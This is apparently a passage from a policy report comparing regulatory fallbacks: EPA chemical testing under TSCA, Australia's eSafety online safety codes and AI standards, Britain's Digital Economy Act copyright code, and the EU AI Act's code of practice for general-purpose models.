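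This is the closest of the American cases to frontier AI. A regulator can't demand a test result that doesn't exist, and chemical companies knew far more than the EPA about what they made and how people used it. An AI developer likewise has the model and the staff who know it best, and it decides which dangerous abilities to test for. But chemical companies had the advantage of an internationally agreed list of what to test.

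### A power that required evidence first

Under section 4 of the Toxic Substances Control Act, the EPA could make companies test a chemical only by issuing a formal rule. To do so, it had to find that:

- existing data were insufficient to determine or predict the chemical's effects;
- testing was necessary to get the data; and
- either the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or companies produced it in substantial quantities and there was, or might be, substantial exposure of people or release into the environment.

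The EPA could easily show that these chemicals were produced in large quantities, but it had difficulty showing exposure. Its officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they needed to know how many people came into contact with a chemical, by what route, in what amount and for how long, and that they had to estimate most of this (GAO, *Chemical Regulation*, 2005). In *High Hopes, Low Marks*, Environmental Defense's final assessment of the Challenge, Denison (2007) called it a "classic Catch 22" that the EPA had to make its case for testing with little or no data.

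Officials told GAO that a test rule took two to ten years to finish. The EPA had used section 4 to require testing of fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals in commerce when it began its reviews in 1979.

The Act also gave companies a reason not to look for problems. A company that learned of a substantial risk had to tell the EPA immediately, but it had no general duty to run tests. It usually didn't have to report reassuring results either.

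The EPA had tried to avoid rulemaking by negotiating with companies. In 1984 a federal court stopped it from using voluntary testing agreements in place of rules for chemicals that an official committee had designated for testing. The EPA then switched to consent agreements, which it considered enforceable. Under these it did not have to make the findings on risk and exposure that a rule required, and testing usually began within a year, but they worked only with willing companies. By 2005 the agreements covered about 60 chemicals.

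Industry representatives told GAO that the EPA already had enough power, because it could use another section of the Act to collect companies' existing exposure data and studies, then use them to justify a test rule. EPA officials replied that this two-step process was slow and costly. The industry was right about the law, and in August 2006 the EPA issued reporting rules for 243 orphans. But by then the Challenge was almost eight years old, and the EPA was still gathering the evidence it needed to propose most of its test rules.

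### Many promises, half of them kept

By July 2004, 401 companies and 103 consortia were sponsoring chemicals directly. Together with the international programme, they had taken on 2,222 chemicals, some of which were not on the original list. The EPA said this total exceeded all expectations. Denison started with the 2,782 chemicals on the original list and removed those that the EPA had exempted or dropped and those that foreign or US government sponsors were handling. Companies had sponsored 1,899 of the remaining 2,164, or 88 percent.

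The threat alone can't explain such a high share. Suppose a full set of tests would have cost a company 100, and that in late 1999 it could foresee how the EPA would treat orphans. By mid-2007 test rules covered only 6 percent of them, with data due in May 2007. At a discount rate of 7 percent, the expected cost of staying out was about 4. Companies couldn't have known the exact figure, but they could see how seldom the EPA had used section 4.

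However, sponsorship was often cheap. Companies could submit old studies, share the work through a consortium, and group similar chemicals so that they only had to test a few from each group. The EPA's list of sponsors shows more than two dozen oil companies with 392 chemicals each, presumably the same ones. If so, a single joint decision accounted for more than a quarter of the chemicals sponsored directly. The EPA also published the names of sponsors, and Environmental Defense publicly criticised companies that did not take part.

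The sponsors were much worse at delivering the data. Denison gives the position in July 2007, two and a half years after final data sets were due:

| | Sponsored directly | International programme | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals sponsored | 1,165 | 734 | 1,899 |
| First submission received | 1,134 (97%) | 381 (52%) | 1,515 (80%) |
| Final data set received | 629 (54%) | 330 (45%) | 959 (51%) |

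So at most about half of the data sets can have arrived on time. Companies in the international programme had some excuse, because a government usually had to review their work before it went further. But nearly half of the final data sets were also missing from direct sponsors, who did not have that excuse.

The EPA's threat was directed at companies that refused to sign up, which probably explains much of this. A company could remove its chemical from the candidates for a test rule by writing a letter, which took little effort. If it then failed to deliver, the EPA could do little more than send a reminder, as it did in April 2004 to sponsors with overdue plans. A delivery deadline, with a test rule for any sponsor that missed it, would also have put pressure on the companies that signed up. But even that threat would have been weak, because the EPA would have needed the same findings to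 carry it out.

### Old studies and estimates

Sponsors proposed new tests for fewer than 10 percent of the data points. They planned to fill 50 to 60 percent with data from existing experiments, and most of the rest with estimates from computer models or from results for similar chemicals. About 80 percent of the chemicals in the test plans belonged to groups of similar chemicals.

Estimates save money and spare laboratory animals. Two animal welfare groups commented on 62 percent of the test plans, often to argue against testing. But a company that chooses its own method can choose the one most likely to give a reassuring result. Denison wanted sponsors to report the results of every method they used, so that none could accept a favourable estimate and order a real test only when the estimate looked bad. An AI developer would face a similar temptation if it could skip tests on a new model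 because it resembled an older one.

The EPA, Environmental Defense or both said that more testing was or might be needed for 83 percent of the submissions that either reviewed. At least one of them also disagreed with the grounds for nearly half of the proposed groups. These were first submissions, and sponsors revised many of them, so the final data were probably better. By mid-2007, the EPA had drafted only five hazard assessments from final submissions, and it found gaps in the data for at least two.

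The average grade that Environmental Defense gave sponsors' first submissions also fell, from 3.4 in 2001 to 1.8 in 2006, on a scale where an A counts as 4. Sponsors may have become careless as the threat of test rules faded, or the best-prepared companies may have submitted first.

### The orphans

The EPA proposed its first test rule on 26 December 2000, for 37 chemicals that no company had sponsored. Companies could still sponsor a chemical after that date, but they faced a sensible, mild penalty for waiting. They had to submit complete studies, while earlier sponsors could submit summaries.

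The final rule came in March 2006, more than five years later, and covered 17 chemicals. The EPA then withdrew the requirement for one of them. In July 2007, 265 chemicals were still orphans, and the EPA had ordered tests on 16. It hoped to propose a second rule in 2008 for up to about 40 more.

Denison and Tracy (2012) describe what the EPA proposed for the last 45 orphans, more than 13 years after the Challenge began. The EPA proposed a test rule for 23 of them, the only ones for which it could make the exposure findings. For the other 22 it proposed a rule on significant new uses, which requires companies to notify the agency before starting one. The Environmental Defense Fund noted that some orphans had already dropped out of earlier test rules because the EPA lacked evidence of substantial exposure or release.

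The exposure requirement had a rationale, since testing a chemical that never leaves a sealed factory process may be a poor use of money and animals. But the EPA often couldn't tell whether exposure was low or it simply lacked information. The companies were in the best position to know, and under section 4 they could avoid a test by saying nothing.

Companies later sponsored a smaller share of newer chemicals, which suggests that the Challenge had achieved something, even with a weak threat. By 2002 another 574 chemicals had reached high volumes without being part of any programme. Trade associations announced their own programme for these in 2005, and by July 2007 companies had sponsored 231 of them, or 40 percent, compared with 88 percent in the original Challenge. The newer programme had been running for less time, which may explain part of the gap, but it also lacked an EPA plan to write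 test rules for unsponsored chemicals.

### The industry's account

According to Denison, the American Chemistry Council said there had never been any "toxic ignorance", because companies had the data all along and the Challenge merely let them show it. The council also said the programme was finished and had supplied complete data on more than 2,200 chemicals.

The first claim is partly right. About 6,800 of the existing studies that sponsors submitted, or 59 percent, had not been public before. Their release was probably the programme's largest benefit to the public. The EPA took the number as a sign that many companies had made serious efforts to evaluate their chemicals. But unpublished studies filled only about a third of the data points, and sponsors produced most of the estimates in response to the Challenge.

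The second claim was wrong. By Denison's count, companies had submitted final data sets for 1,195 chemicals, including 236 that were not on the original list. The council's figure is close to the number of chemicals that companies had promised to cover. Outsiders would have struggled to check it, because the industry had abandoned the public tracking system it had promised and the EPA seldom updated its own list. Environmental Defense kept the only current record, in a spreadsheet.

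Denison's own judgment also changed. Denison called the Challenge "incredibly successful" as a whole in Environmental Defense's *10% Of High-Volume Chemicals Still Need Company Sponsors* (2004), but gave the industry a D three years later. In 2004 most companies had signed up but the final data were not yet due, so any assessment of the programme rested mainly on companies' promises.

The data were useful even though they were incomplete. By December 2006 the EPA had run an automated screen on 755 chemicals and put 213 of them in the group that most needed a closer look. It couldn't assign another 272 to a group without a manual review.

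### Test orders since 2016

Congress rewrote section 4 in June 2016. The EPA can now require tests by issuing an order to the companies if it finds that a chemical may present an unreasonable risk. It still needs a rule if it relies on quantity and exposure, according to the text on OMB.report. This change alone would have done little for the orphan chemicals, because the EPA had based its 2006 rule on exposure.

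A second, more important change is that section 4 now also lets the EPA order new information when it determines that it needs the information for certain purposes, such as evaluating a chemical's risk. The EPA doesn't first have to show that the chemical may be dangerous or that many people are exposed to it.

The EPA has used these powers sparingly. Its *List of Chemicals Subject to Section 4 Test Orders* contains 15 chemicals. The first order dates from March 2020, almost four years after the reform. Nine chemicals followed in January 2021, and the EPA issued further orders on eight of those in 2022. The other five are PFAS, a family of long-lasting synthetic chemicals.

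Prero, Culleen and colleagues (2025), in *Pesticides and Chemicals*, report that the EPA had projected about 14 orders a year for fiscal years 2024 to 2026 but issued none in 2025. In its *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), Beveridge & Diamond found no orders since October 2024 and expected none until companies had submitted existing studies on several chemicals, which are now due in May 2027. Fifteen chemicals in ten years is slower than the EPA's pace under the old section 4, which averaged up to seven a year.

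Part of the reason is that an order still takes a lot of work. The EPA says that specialists from across the agency have to choose the tests and estimate their cost, and that staff must identify every company concerned and settle any confidentiality claims before they can name a company.

The EPA no longer has to prove exposure to a chemical before ordering a test, but the courts have set a demanding standard for showing that the test is necessary. In March 2022 the agency ordered seven companies to test the long-term toxicity of 1,1,2-trichloroethane, a solvent used in making plastics, by studying reproduction in birds. Judge Henderson (2024), writing for a unanimous panel of the D.C. Circuit, threw out the order because the EPA had not provided substantial evidence that the test was necessary. The court also held that the agency couldn't defend an order with information it hadn't made public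 when it issued the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Industry Wins First Case Fighting EPA's Chemical Test Authority* (2024).

Companies also complain that the EPA orders tests that don't work. Bergeson & Campbell's *B&C® Consortia Management Comments Quoted in Inside EPA Article* (2026) gives examples from a firm that manages groups of companies under test orders. All nine orders from January 2021 required wipe samples from workers' hands, but the firm says nobody had validated the method for that purpose, and the equipment was either unsuitable for the chemicals or not on sale. For another chemical, the firm warned that a study using treated sediment and water wasn't feasible. The EPA allowed a trial, which the firm says confirmed this.

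The firm represents companies that would rather not test, but its examples are specific and point to a difficulty for any regulator that designs tests for products their makers understand better than it does. The first known lawsuit over a test order since the 2024 ruling was on hold in July 2026.

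## When the regulator had to write the code: Australia and Britain

The EPA wrote test rules for only a few of the chemicals nobody had sponsored, but regulators in Australia and Britain wrote whole codes. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner (eSafety), refused two of eight industry codes in May 2023, and its binding standards took effect 19 months later. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, published a draft code on copyright seven weeks after Parliament passed the law behind it, but no version of the code took effect.

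Besides restricting harmful content, the Australian rules require reports to the regulator, including from generative AI services.

### Eight draft codes

Australia's Online Safety Act took effect on 23 January 2022. In it, Parliament asked the eSafety Commissioner to make reasonable efforts to have a code registered within six months for each of eight sections of the online industry, or a standard within twelve months. But the Act also gave an industry body at least 120 days to write a code, and when eSafety sent its requests to six trade associations on 11 April, fewer than 120 days of the six months were left.

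The first codes were to cover the worst material, classed as 1A (child sexual exploitation, pro-terror material and extreme violence) and 1B (other material about crime, violence and drugs). eSafety set a deadline of 9 September 2022 and then extended it to 18 November. The associations met the later deadline.

None of the eight drafts passed. InnovationAus' *Industry releases draft online safety codes, reveals eSafety concerns* reports that eSafety objected to the reporting timeframes in all of them, and to the systems for detecting and removing class 1A material in every draft except the internet providers'. In its *Statement of Preliminary Views* (2023) on the messaging code, eSafety also objected that the draft protected "Australian end-users", whereas the Act referred to end-users in Australia. The associations submitted new versions on 31 March 2023.

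A code was adequate if it provided "appropriate community safeguards", a test about as vague as the FCC's test of whether ratings were "acceptable". eSafety reduced the uncertainty by publishing 11 policy positions before drafting began and commenting in writing on the first drafts, so the companies knew what was missing when they revised them.

eSafety accepted five codes, refused two and postponed its decision on search engines. The dates below come from the eSafety Commissioner's *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety* and the eSafety Commissioner's *Background to the Phase 1 industry codes*:

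| | Five accepted codes | Search engine code | Two refused sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety's decision | 31 May 2023 | 7 September 2023 | 31 May 2023 |
| Code or standard registered | 16 June 2023 | 12 September 2023 | 21 June 2024 |
| In force | 16 December 2023 | 12 March 2024 | 22 December 2024 |
| Months from request to force | 20 | 23 | 32 |

The draft search engine code didn't sufficiently cover generative AI, which search companies had begun adding to their products. Nobody could have foreseen this gap when eSafety asked for the code. The associations sent a new version within 11 weeks. They probably moved faster because they had just seen eSafety refuse two other codes, but they also had only one problem to fix.

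In the two sectors whose codes were refused, the fallback came a year later than the industry's own codes did elsewhere. At a discount rate of 7 percent, a company gains from that delay only if the regulator's version costs less than 7 percent more than the company's own. The makers of American medicine leaflets could expect a far longer delay.

### Why eSafety refused two codes

One refused code covered "designated internet services", a category that includes most websites and apps as well as online storage for files and photographs. The other covered email, messaging, gaming and dating services.

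eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) for refusing the first code focused on storage services. The industry's draft required only the highest-risk services, such as pornography sites, to look for known images of child sexual abuse. An image is "known" if a recognised organisation has verified it and recorded its digital fingerprint. A company can then find copies by comparing fingerprints, without anyone looking at a customer's files. The draft did not require storage services to look for known images, although offenders often use these services and share log-ins to distribute material.

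eSafety had asked for this duty during the drafting. The associations replied that they couldn't agree, citing privacy and differences between services. eSafety answered that tools that protected privacy were widely available and that some key storage companies already used them. If some members already met the requirement and the code still left it out, the draft may have reflected what the most reluctant members would accept, as Manzini's bargaining model predicts.

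The draft also excused some storage companies from enforcing their own terms of use. A company that considered itself unable to review customers' material didn't have to act on reports of it. eSafety worried that companies would judge their ability by their existing systems and never make feasible changes. It thought they could at least make enquiries or send a warning.

### How the standards differed

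eSafety published draft standards for both sectors on 20 November 2023. According to the eSafety Commissioner's *Explanatory Statement* (2024), it emailed 201 organisations and people, held two roundtables and received 51 submissions. One of these, from the internet industry association DIGI (2024), ran to 50 pages and disputed, among much else, the use of "appropriate" as a standard of compliance. The industry was now complaining about the same vague word that had governed its own codes.

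Encryption caused the most serious dispute. End-to-end encryption prevents even the company that runs a service from reading what its users send, so critics feared that a duty to detect illegal images would force companies to weaken it. eSafety replied in its *Statement on end-to-end encryption and draft industry standards* that it had never expected companies to do this. The final text explicitly exempts them from building a way to decrypt messages or making their encryption less effective, but requires them to take appropriate alternative action.

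The eSafety Commissioner's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) closes the gaps that led to the refusal. Storage services must detect and remove known abuse images and pro-terror material where feasible. They must also enforce their terms of use and, if taken to court, produce evidence of what they did. Those with at least 500,000 monthly users in Australia must invest every year in better ways to detect and deter such material.

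The standards were also easier to enforce. Under the 2021 Act, a company that broke a standard risked a penalty at once, while one that broke an industry code risked a penalty only if it then disobeyed an eSafety direction to comply. The fallback was stricter than the industry's draft in both content and enforcement, which gave other sectors a reason to avoid it.

Writing the standard in 2024 also let eSafety address generative AI. The industry's draft from March 2023 divided services into five special types, none of them for this technology. eSafety's standard added two, one for risky AI generators and another for sites that distribute models.

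### What AI services must do and report

A "high impact generative AI" service lets people produce material with a machine learning model and can generate pornography or content that Australian law bans. A service is outside this category if its controls make the risk immaterial. This rewards good safeguards, as California's Proposition 65 does by exempting a business that can show its chemical is safe, but in Australia the company makes the first judgement itself. Unless it falls into another exempt category, a service excluded in this way must still assess its risks, including those from AI features, and keep a record that eSafety can demand.

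Services in the category must stop their models from producing child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. They must regularly test the models for this risk and promptly adjust them if they find a problem. They must also look for child abuse material in training data, users' requests and the model's output. Pro-terror material includes instructions for a terrorist act, so the testing covers some dangerous knowledge as well as images.

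A model distribution platform is a site where people can upload models for others to use. Its terms must require uploaders to take appropriate steps to reduce the risk that a model will produce the same two kinds of material. If the platform learns that someone has misused a model in this way, it must act, for example by limiting access. The platform is mostly not responsible for what people generate elsewhere with a downloaded model, but it must let users complain about that too.

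There are three main ways for eSafety to get information from these companies:

- **Notice of changes.** A company that decides to add or remove a feature must tell eSafety as soon as practicable, and again once it has made the change. It can stay silent if it reasonably believes that the change won't significantly increase the risk of generating high impact material.
- **Compliance reports.** eSafety can demand one a year, due within two months, but couldn't demand the first until December 2025. An AI generator must describe its measures with supporting evidence, the amount of illegal material it found, how it found it and what it did. It must also explain any limits on its ability to find such material. A model platform must count the models that broke its rules.
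- **Reports on feasibility.** If a company says it can't use a particular detection system, eSafety can require it to justify this and describe what it did instead.

The notice of changes comes closest to telling a regulator about a new AI model before release. But the company decides whether a change is risky enough to report, and the standard doesn't make clear whether replacing the underlying model counts as adding a feature. The compliance report is more useful for checking safeguards because the company has to supply evidence, but it goes to eSafety and the standard doesn't require anyone to publish it.

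Another weakness is the standard's treatment of developers that supply trained models for other businesses to build into their products. It classes them as enterprise services, in the lowest risk tier. They must hand over certain documents on request and report risky changes, but they don't have to test models or file compliance reports. The business that offers the product to the public has those duties if the product is risky enough, yet it may know little about how the model works. According to the standard, some AI services lack "sufficient visibility and control of their models". A developer that runs its own public chatbot can't avoid the duties this way.

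### The second round and compliance

On 1 July 2024, ten days after registering the standards, eSafety asked for codes to keep children away from pornography and other age-restricted material. It again extended the deadline, from December 2024 to the end of February 2025. By 9 September 2025 it had registered nine codes without having to write a standard for any sector. The trade associations published a statement headed *Australia’s digital industry associations welcome registration of remaining Online Safety Codes* (2025).

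The first refusals probably made the threat more credible. But the industry also had more experience by then, and the government was planning stricter laws, including a ban on social media accounts for under-16s.

The last six codes took effect on 9 March 2026. Chatbots must now keep users under 18 away from pornography, extreme violence and content about self-harm and eating disorders. Asking users to state their age isn't enough, according to Mondaq's *New Online Safety Codes Require Age Verification For Explicit Content*. The maximum fine is A$49.5 million. (Mondaq gives A$9.9 million, exactly a fifth of that, which is probably the figure for an individual.)

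A week before the deadline, Reuters checked 50 popular text-based AI products. iTnews' *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines* gives the results:

| What the product had done | Number |
|---|---|
| Introduced or announced age checks | 9 |
| Filtered content for everyone, or planned to block Australians | 11 |
| Taken no apparent steps | 30 |

Most of the large chat assistants had started to comply. Free-riding would produce this pattern, but some of the 30 may not have known about the codes. Nottingham pointed out when criticising the first drafts that a registered code binds everyone who provides the service in Australia, whatever their size and whether or not they are a business. DIGI's head of policy, Jennifer Duxbury, who led the drafting of the AI code, said eSafety was trying to notify chatbot services but that each was responsible for knowing the law. Four companion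 chatbot companies told Reuters that they planned to comply but didn't say how, so the count may somewhat overstate non-compliance.

eSafety also questioned four AI companion services and published a summary of their answers in March 2026. None had a meaningful age check, according to Biometric Update's *Companion chatbots not doing enough to protect kids*, and most didn't automatically refer users to help when they wrote about suicide or self-harm. Two had no dedicated moderation staff and didn't adequately test for ways to misuse their products. eSafety estimates that about 200,000 Australian children have used an AI companion. Its questions brought out facts that the companies had little reason to advertise.

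The best-known enforcement under the 2024 standards concerned "nudify" services, which turn photographs of real people into fake nudes. eSafety formally warned a British company behind several of them in 2025, and the company blocked Australian users that November. Around the same time, Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing AI models, changed its terms to require uploaders to reduce the risks named in the standard. Both examples suggest the standards can affect foreign companies, at least when eSafety contacts them directly.

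That approach is slow when there are hundreds of small services. eSafety has said it will take enforcement action where non-compliance is systemic, and it told Reuters that it might act against search engines and app stores that lead people to non-compliant AI products. There are far fewer search engines and app stores than AI services, and they have much more to lose.

### Parliament replaces the codes

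On 25 November 2026 the Australian Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which will replace the industry codes and standards after a year. Companies will have a direct legal duty to make their services as safe as is reasonably practicable. Daily Maverick's *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026) reports a maximum fine of A$109 million or 5 percent of global turnover, whichever is greater.

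The government had relied on an official review of the 2021 Act. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026) reports that the review found the existing approach had brought important protections but was no longer sufficient. It lists escape from a "burdensome and complicated co-regulatory code-making framework" among the benefits of reform. Reset.Tech Australia (2024), a campaign group, had said that the first round of drafting angered industry and exhausted the public interest representatives who took part.

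The 2021 law still led to binding rules for every section of the industry. But the first complete set took almost three years and covered only some kinds of harm, and each further kind needed another round of negotiation. A general duty avoids this by leaving more for companies, eSafety and the courts to interpret. Duxbury complained that the new law is too vague for businesses to know how to comply.

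Mondaq's *Digital Duty Of Care* (2026) says the draft bill would create a separate category for services that let people generate material with AI and share it online. The bill would also require annual risk assessments. WSOC-TV's *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* reports that the opposition has promised to repeal the law if it wins the 2028 election, and that the American ambassador objected to the burden on US companies.

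### Britain's copyright notices

Britain's Digital Economy Act 2010 targeted people who shared films and music illegally. A rights holder, such as a record company, could report an internet address to the provider that served it. The provider would have to notify the subscriber and, on request, give the rights holder an anonymous list of subscribers with repeated reports against them. The rights holder could then ask a court for the subscribers' names.

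A code had to settle the details of these duties, such as what counted as evidence and how many reports put someone on a list. The industry could write the code and submit it to Ofcom for approval. If there was no approved code, Ofcom had to make one, though it could wait until six months after the duties came into force in June 2010.

In Britain, the providers and rights holders were never likely to agree. The providers would have paid part of the cost of protecting other companies' sales, and their duties had no practical effect until a code existed, so they gained from delay. Rights holders had little reason to offer concessions if they expected better terms from Ofcom. In Australia, each group of companies had been writing rules for itself and didn't need an opposing industry's consent.

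Ofcom published a draft before the deadline, on 28 May 2010. It covered the seven fixed-line providers with more than 400,000 subscribers. A subscriber who received three notices within a year would go on the list. Leaving out small providers spared them the cost but meant that determined infringers could switch to them.

BT and TalkTalk, two of the largest providers, asked the High Court to review the Act. They argued that it was disproportionate and broke EU law on privacy, online commerce and telecommunications. In April 2011 the court rejected almost all of their arguments, but it ruled that providers couldn't be made to contribute to Ofcom's costs. In March 2012 the Court of Appeal held that providers didn't have to help pay for the subscriber appeals system either.

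The providers had lost the main argument but won on part of the costs. The government had planned for rights holders to pay 75 percent of the scheme's costs and providers 25 percent. After the rulings it had to redraft the order that divided the costs, and Ofcom published a revised code in June 2012. Ministers withdrew the costs order in early 2013 because it conflicted with Treasury rules on charging, and the code couldn't start without the order.

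In July 2014 the government backed a voluntary programme in place of the code. BT, Sky, TalkTalk and Virgin Media agreed to forward warnings from the film and music industries, and the government put £3.5 million into an accompanying publicity campaign. The providers accepted this voluntary scheme only after the threat of a compulsory one had faded. It had no penalties, and it dropped the requirement to give rights holders lists of repeat infringers. The first warnings went out in January 2017, almost seven years after the Act passed, and they stopped in 2019.

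### Why only one fallback took effect

Ofcom was at least as capable of writing a code as eSafety. It drafted one in seven weeks, while eSafety took almost six months after the refusals to publish its draft standards. But eSafety could then issue a standard itself after a month of public consultation. Australia's Parliament could strike the standard down but didn't have to vote for it, and each company paid its own costs of complying. Ofcom's code, by contrast, depended on a separate order about money, which ministers had to write and Britain's Parliament had to approve.

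eSafety therefore needed less political help. When it refused the two codes in 2023, the minister's statement, the Australian Government's *eSafety Commissioner makes decision industry codes*, merely noted the decision and said more work was needed. That was enough, because nobody in government had to do anything further. Ofcom needed continuing support from ministers, and it had lost the government that wanted the law. Labour had pushed the Act through in the last days before the May 2010 election, and the Liberal Democrats, who had opposed it in the Commons, then entered government with the Conservatives.

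Ofcom would also have had far fewer companies to supervise than eSafety. Its code would have covered seven, all based in Britain and already regulated by Ofcom. eSafety's rules apply to any website, app or AI service with users in Australia, including many whose operators have no staff there.

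## The European Union's code of practice for AI models

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applied the fallback design to companies that make frontier AI. The Act called for a code of practice by 2 May 2025. If no adequate code was ready by 2 August, the European Commission, the EU's executive, could write common rules itself. Thirteen independent experts finished the code on 10 July 2025, and most of the leading American and European developers signed it.

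The fallback's contribution is harder to judge here than in the American cases, because AI companies had to provide information under the Act itself, with or without a code, and their duties began on the day the fallback became available. Grocers, by contrast, did not have to give shoppers nutrition figures for raw food unless the fallback took effect.

### What companies must disclose, and to whom

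The Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. It covers any company that offers such a model in the EU, including those established elsewhere, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 53 applies to all these models. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission's AI Office supervises the companies.

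| What the company must do | Who gets the information | Which models |
|---|---|---|
| Document how it trained and tested the model, and the results | The AI Office and national authorities, if they ask | All |
| Explain the model's abilities and limits | Companies that build products on it | All |
| Adopt a policy for obeying EU copyright law | No fixed recipient | All |
| Summarise the content it used for training | The public | All |
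| Test the model, and assess and reduce its systemic risks | The AI Office, if it asks | Systemic risk |
| Report serious incidents without undue delay | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Systemic risk |

Companies must also protect systemic-risk models against theft and attack. If a company releases a model under a free and open-source licence, it doesn't have to supply the technical documentation or the explanation for product builders, unless the model has systemic risk.

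The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among the dangers that developers of the most advanced models must address. But the Act doesn't require companies to tell the public about any of these dangers. The only document in the table that they must publish is the training summary, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as a help to copyright holders and others with legitimate interests. The summary covers a model's training data and includes little about what the model can do.

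It makes sense to keep some of this confidential, because a detailed account of how a model helped testers plan a biological attack could help a real attacker, and a regulator can read it in private. But then only the AI Office can notice when a company has tested badly or reported too little.

### The steps in Article 56

Article 56 sets out how to produce a code. The text below is the version in force since July 2026, which Holistic AI's *Article 56* reproduces in full.

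The AI Office may invite model developers to help draw up a code, and researchers, campaign groups and others may support the work. The code should cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, including which systemic risks to look for and how to assess them. The code had to be ready by 2 May 2025. The Commission then applies an adequacy test, assessing whether the code covers those duties, and publishes the result.

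The article ends with a fallback. If "a code of practice cannot be finalised" by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate, the Commission "may" provide common rules through an implementing act, a binding measure that it adopts under a power in existing legislation. A committee of member states votes on the draft and can block it.

Article 56 says the Commission "may" impose common rules if a code is not finished in time or is inadequate, so the fallback is discretionary. The article sets no date by which the Commission has to decide, and nobody had drafted common rules in advance. It also sets no minimum level of participation, so a code that no company signed could still count as finished and adequate, although the Commission also has to monitor whether a code is achieving its objectives.

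If the experts had failed and the Commission had done nothing, companies would still have had every duty in the table for their new models from 2 August 2025. Models already on the market had two more years. Each company would have had to work out for itself what counted as a proper risk assessment, and from August 2026 the AI Office could have fined it for getting this wrong. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, which is €3 billion for a company with a turnover of €100 billion.

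A company can avoid this uncertainty by signing the code. Signing doesn't change what the Act requires, but it lets the company point to the code to show that it complies. A company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies by other adequate means.

### How thirteen experts wrote it

The idea of a code came from France, Germany and Italy. In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the Act, they objected to binding rules for these models and proposed compulsory self-regulation through codes of conduct.

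On 30 July 2024, the AI Office invited people to take part in drafting the code. It received 427 responses to its first consultation, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting. The AI Office appointed 13 unpaid chairs and vice-chairs to write the code. Most were computer scientists or AI governance researchers, and most worked at institutions outside the EU.

In the earlier cases, American broadcasters and Australian trade associations wrote their own schemes, so a reluctant member could hold back the whole group. The experts who wrote the EU's code didn't need the companies' consent, and they adopted some rules that many participants had rejected. A company that disliked the code could only refuse to sign it.

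Companies still had considerable influence, because the code would have looked pointless if no leading developer had signed. They also had their own workshops with the chairs, while other participants were mostly limited to written comments and four plenary meetings, at which few of them could speak. The workshops were partly justified, since the companies know most about the technology and only they would have to follow the code.

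The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. They missed the 2 May deadline, but nothing happened, because Article 56 sets no consequence for missing it. In early July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act's main duties for two years. The Commission refused. The final code came out a week later, and Mistral signed it.

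The published code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

### What the drafters weakened

Earlier drafts listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess. The March draft moved it to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. The final code requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to examine four risks:

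- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm;
- loss of control;
- cyber offence; and
- harmful manipulation.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more freedom to decide which ones matter.

The final version also weakened public transparency, which had a separate commitment in the March draft but is now one measure within a commitment on documentation. Signatories commit to publishing summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information.

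Several members of the European Parliament complained that the drafters had removed public transparency provisions. They were right about the trend, though the final code kept a limited duty to publish. Because the company first judges what it needs to publish, it could publish very little and still claim to follow the code. The Parliament's lead members on the Act nevertheless thought that the compromise kept its core protections.

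Under the code, the AI Office gets much more information than the public does. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a signatory must write a report on the model's risks and safeguards and give it to the AI Office. The Act alone would require the company to supply its documentation only on request. In many cases the code also requires independent outside evaluators, and it sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

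The transparency chapter is simpler. Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* explains that a signatory prepares its documentation before a model goes on the market, keeps old versions, and generally has 14 days to answer requests from the AI Office or from companies using the model. A standard form lists what to record.

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, declared the code adequate on 1 August 2025, 22 days after publication, whereas the FCC had taken 13 months to accept the American television ratings. The speed helped companies, which had to comply from the next day. But the AI Office had appointed the chairs, run the consultations and given the chairs legal advice, so it was partly judging its own work. If it had found the code inadequate, the Commission would have had to write the rules itself or leave companies without any.

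### Who signed and who refused

Twenty-six companies signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. All the large developers that signed at the start were still listed. The list did not include Meta or well-known Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

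The Commission told companies that signing would mean less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance in another way. It also warned that companies outside the code would face stricter checks, according to *AI Act* by the French law firm UGGC Avocats. The EU's legislators have since stated that signing does not give a company a presumption of compliance, although the firm had thought it would.

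Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the Act. The second objection has some merit. The Act requires a company to evaluate its model, for instance, but doesn't generally require it to hire outside evaluators. But a code is meant to add detail, and a company that dislikes the detail can propose another method to the AI Office.

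xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but thought other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions overreach. The Commission accepted the partial signature, so xAI has to show by other means that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright.

Google signed the whole code but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe, particularly if they departed from existing copyright law or exposed trade secrets.

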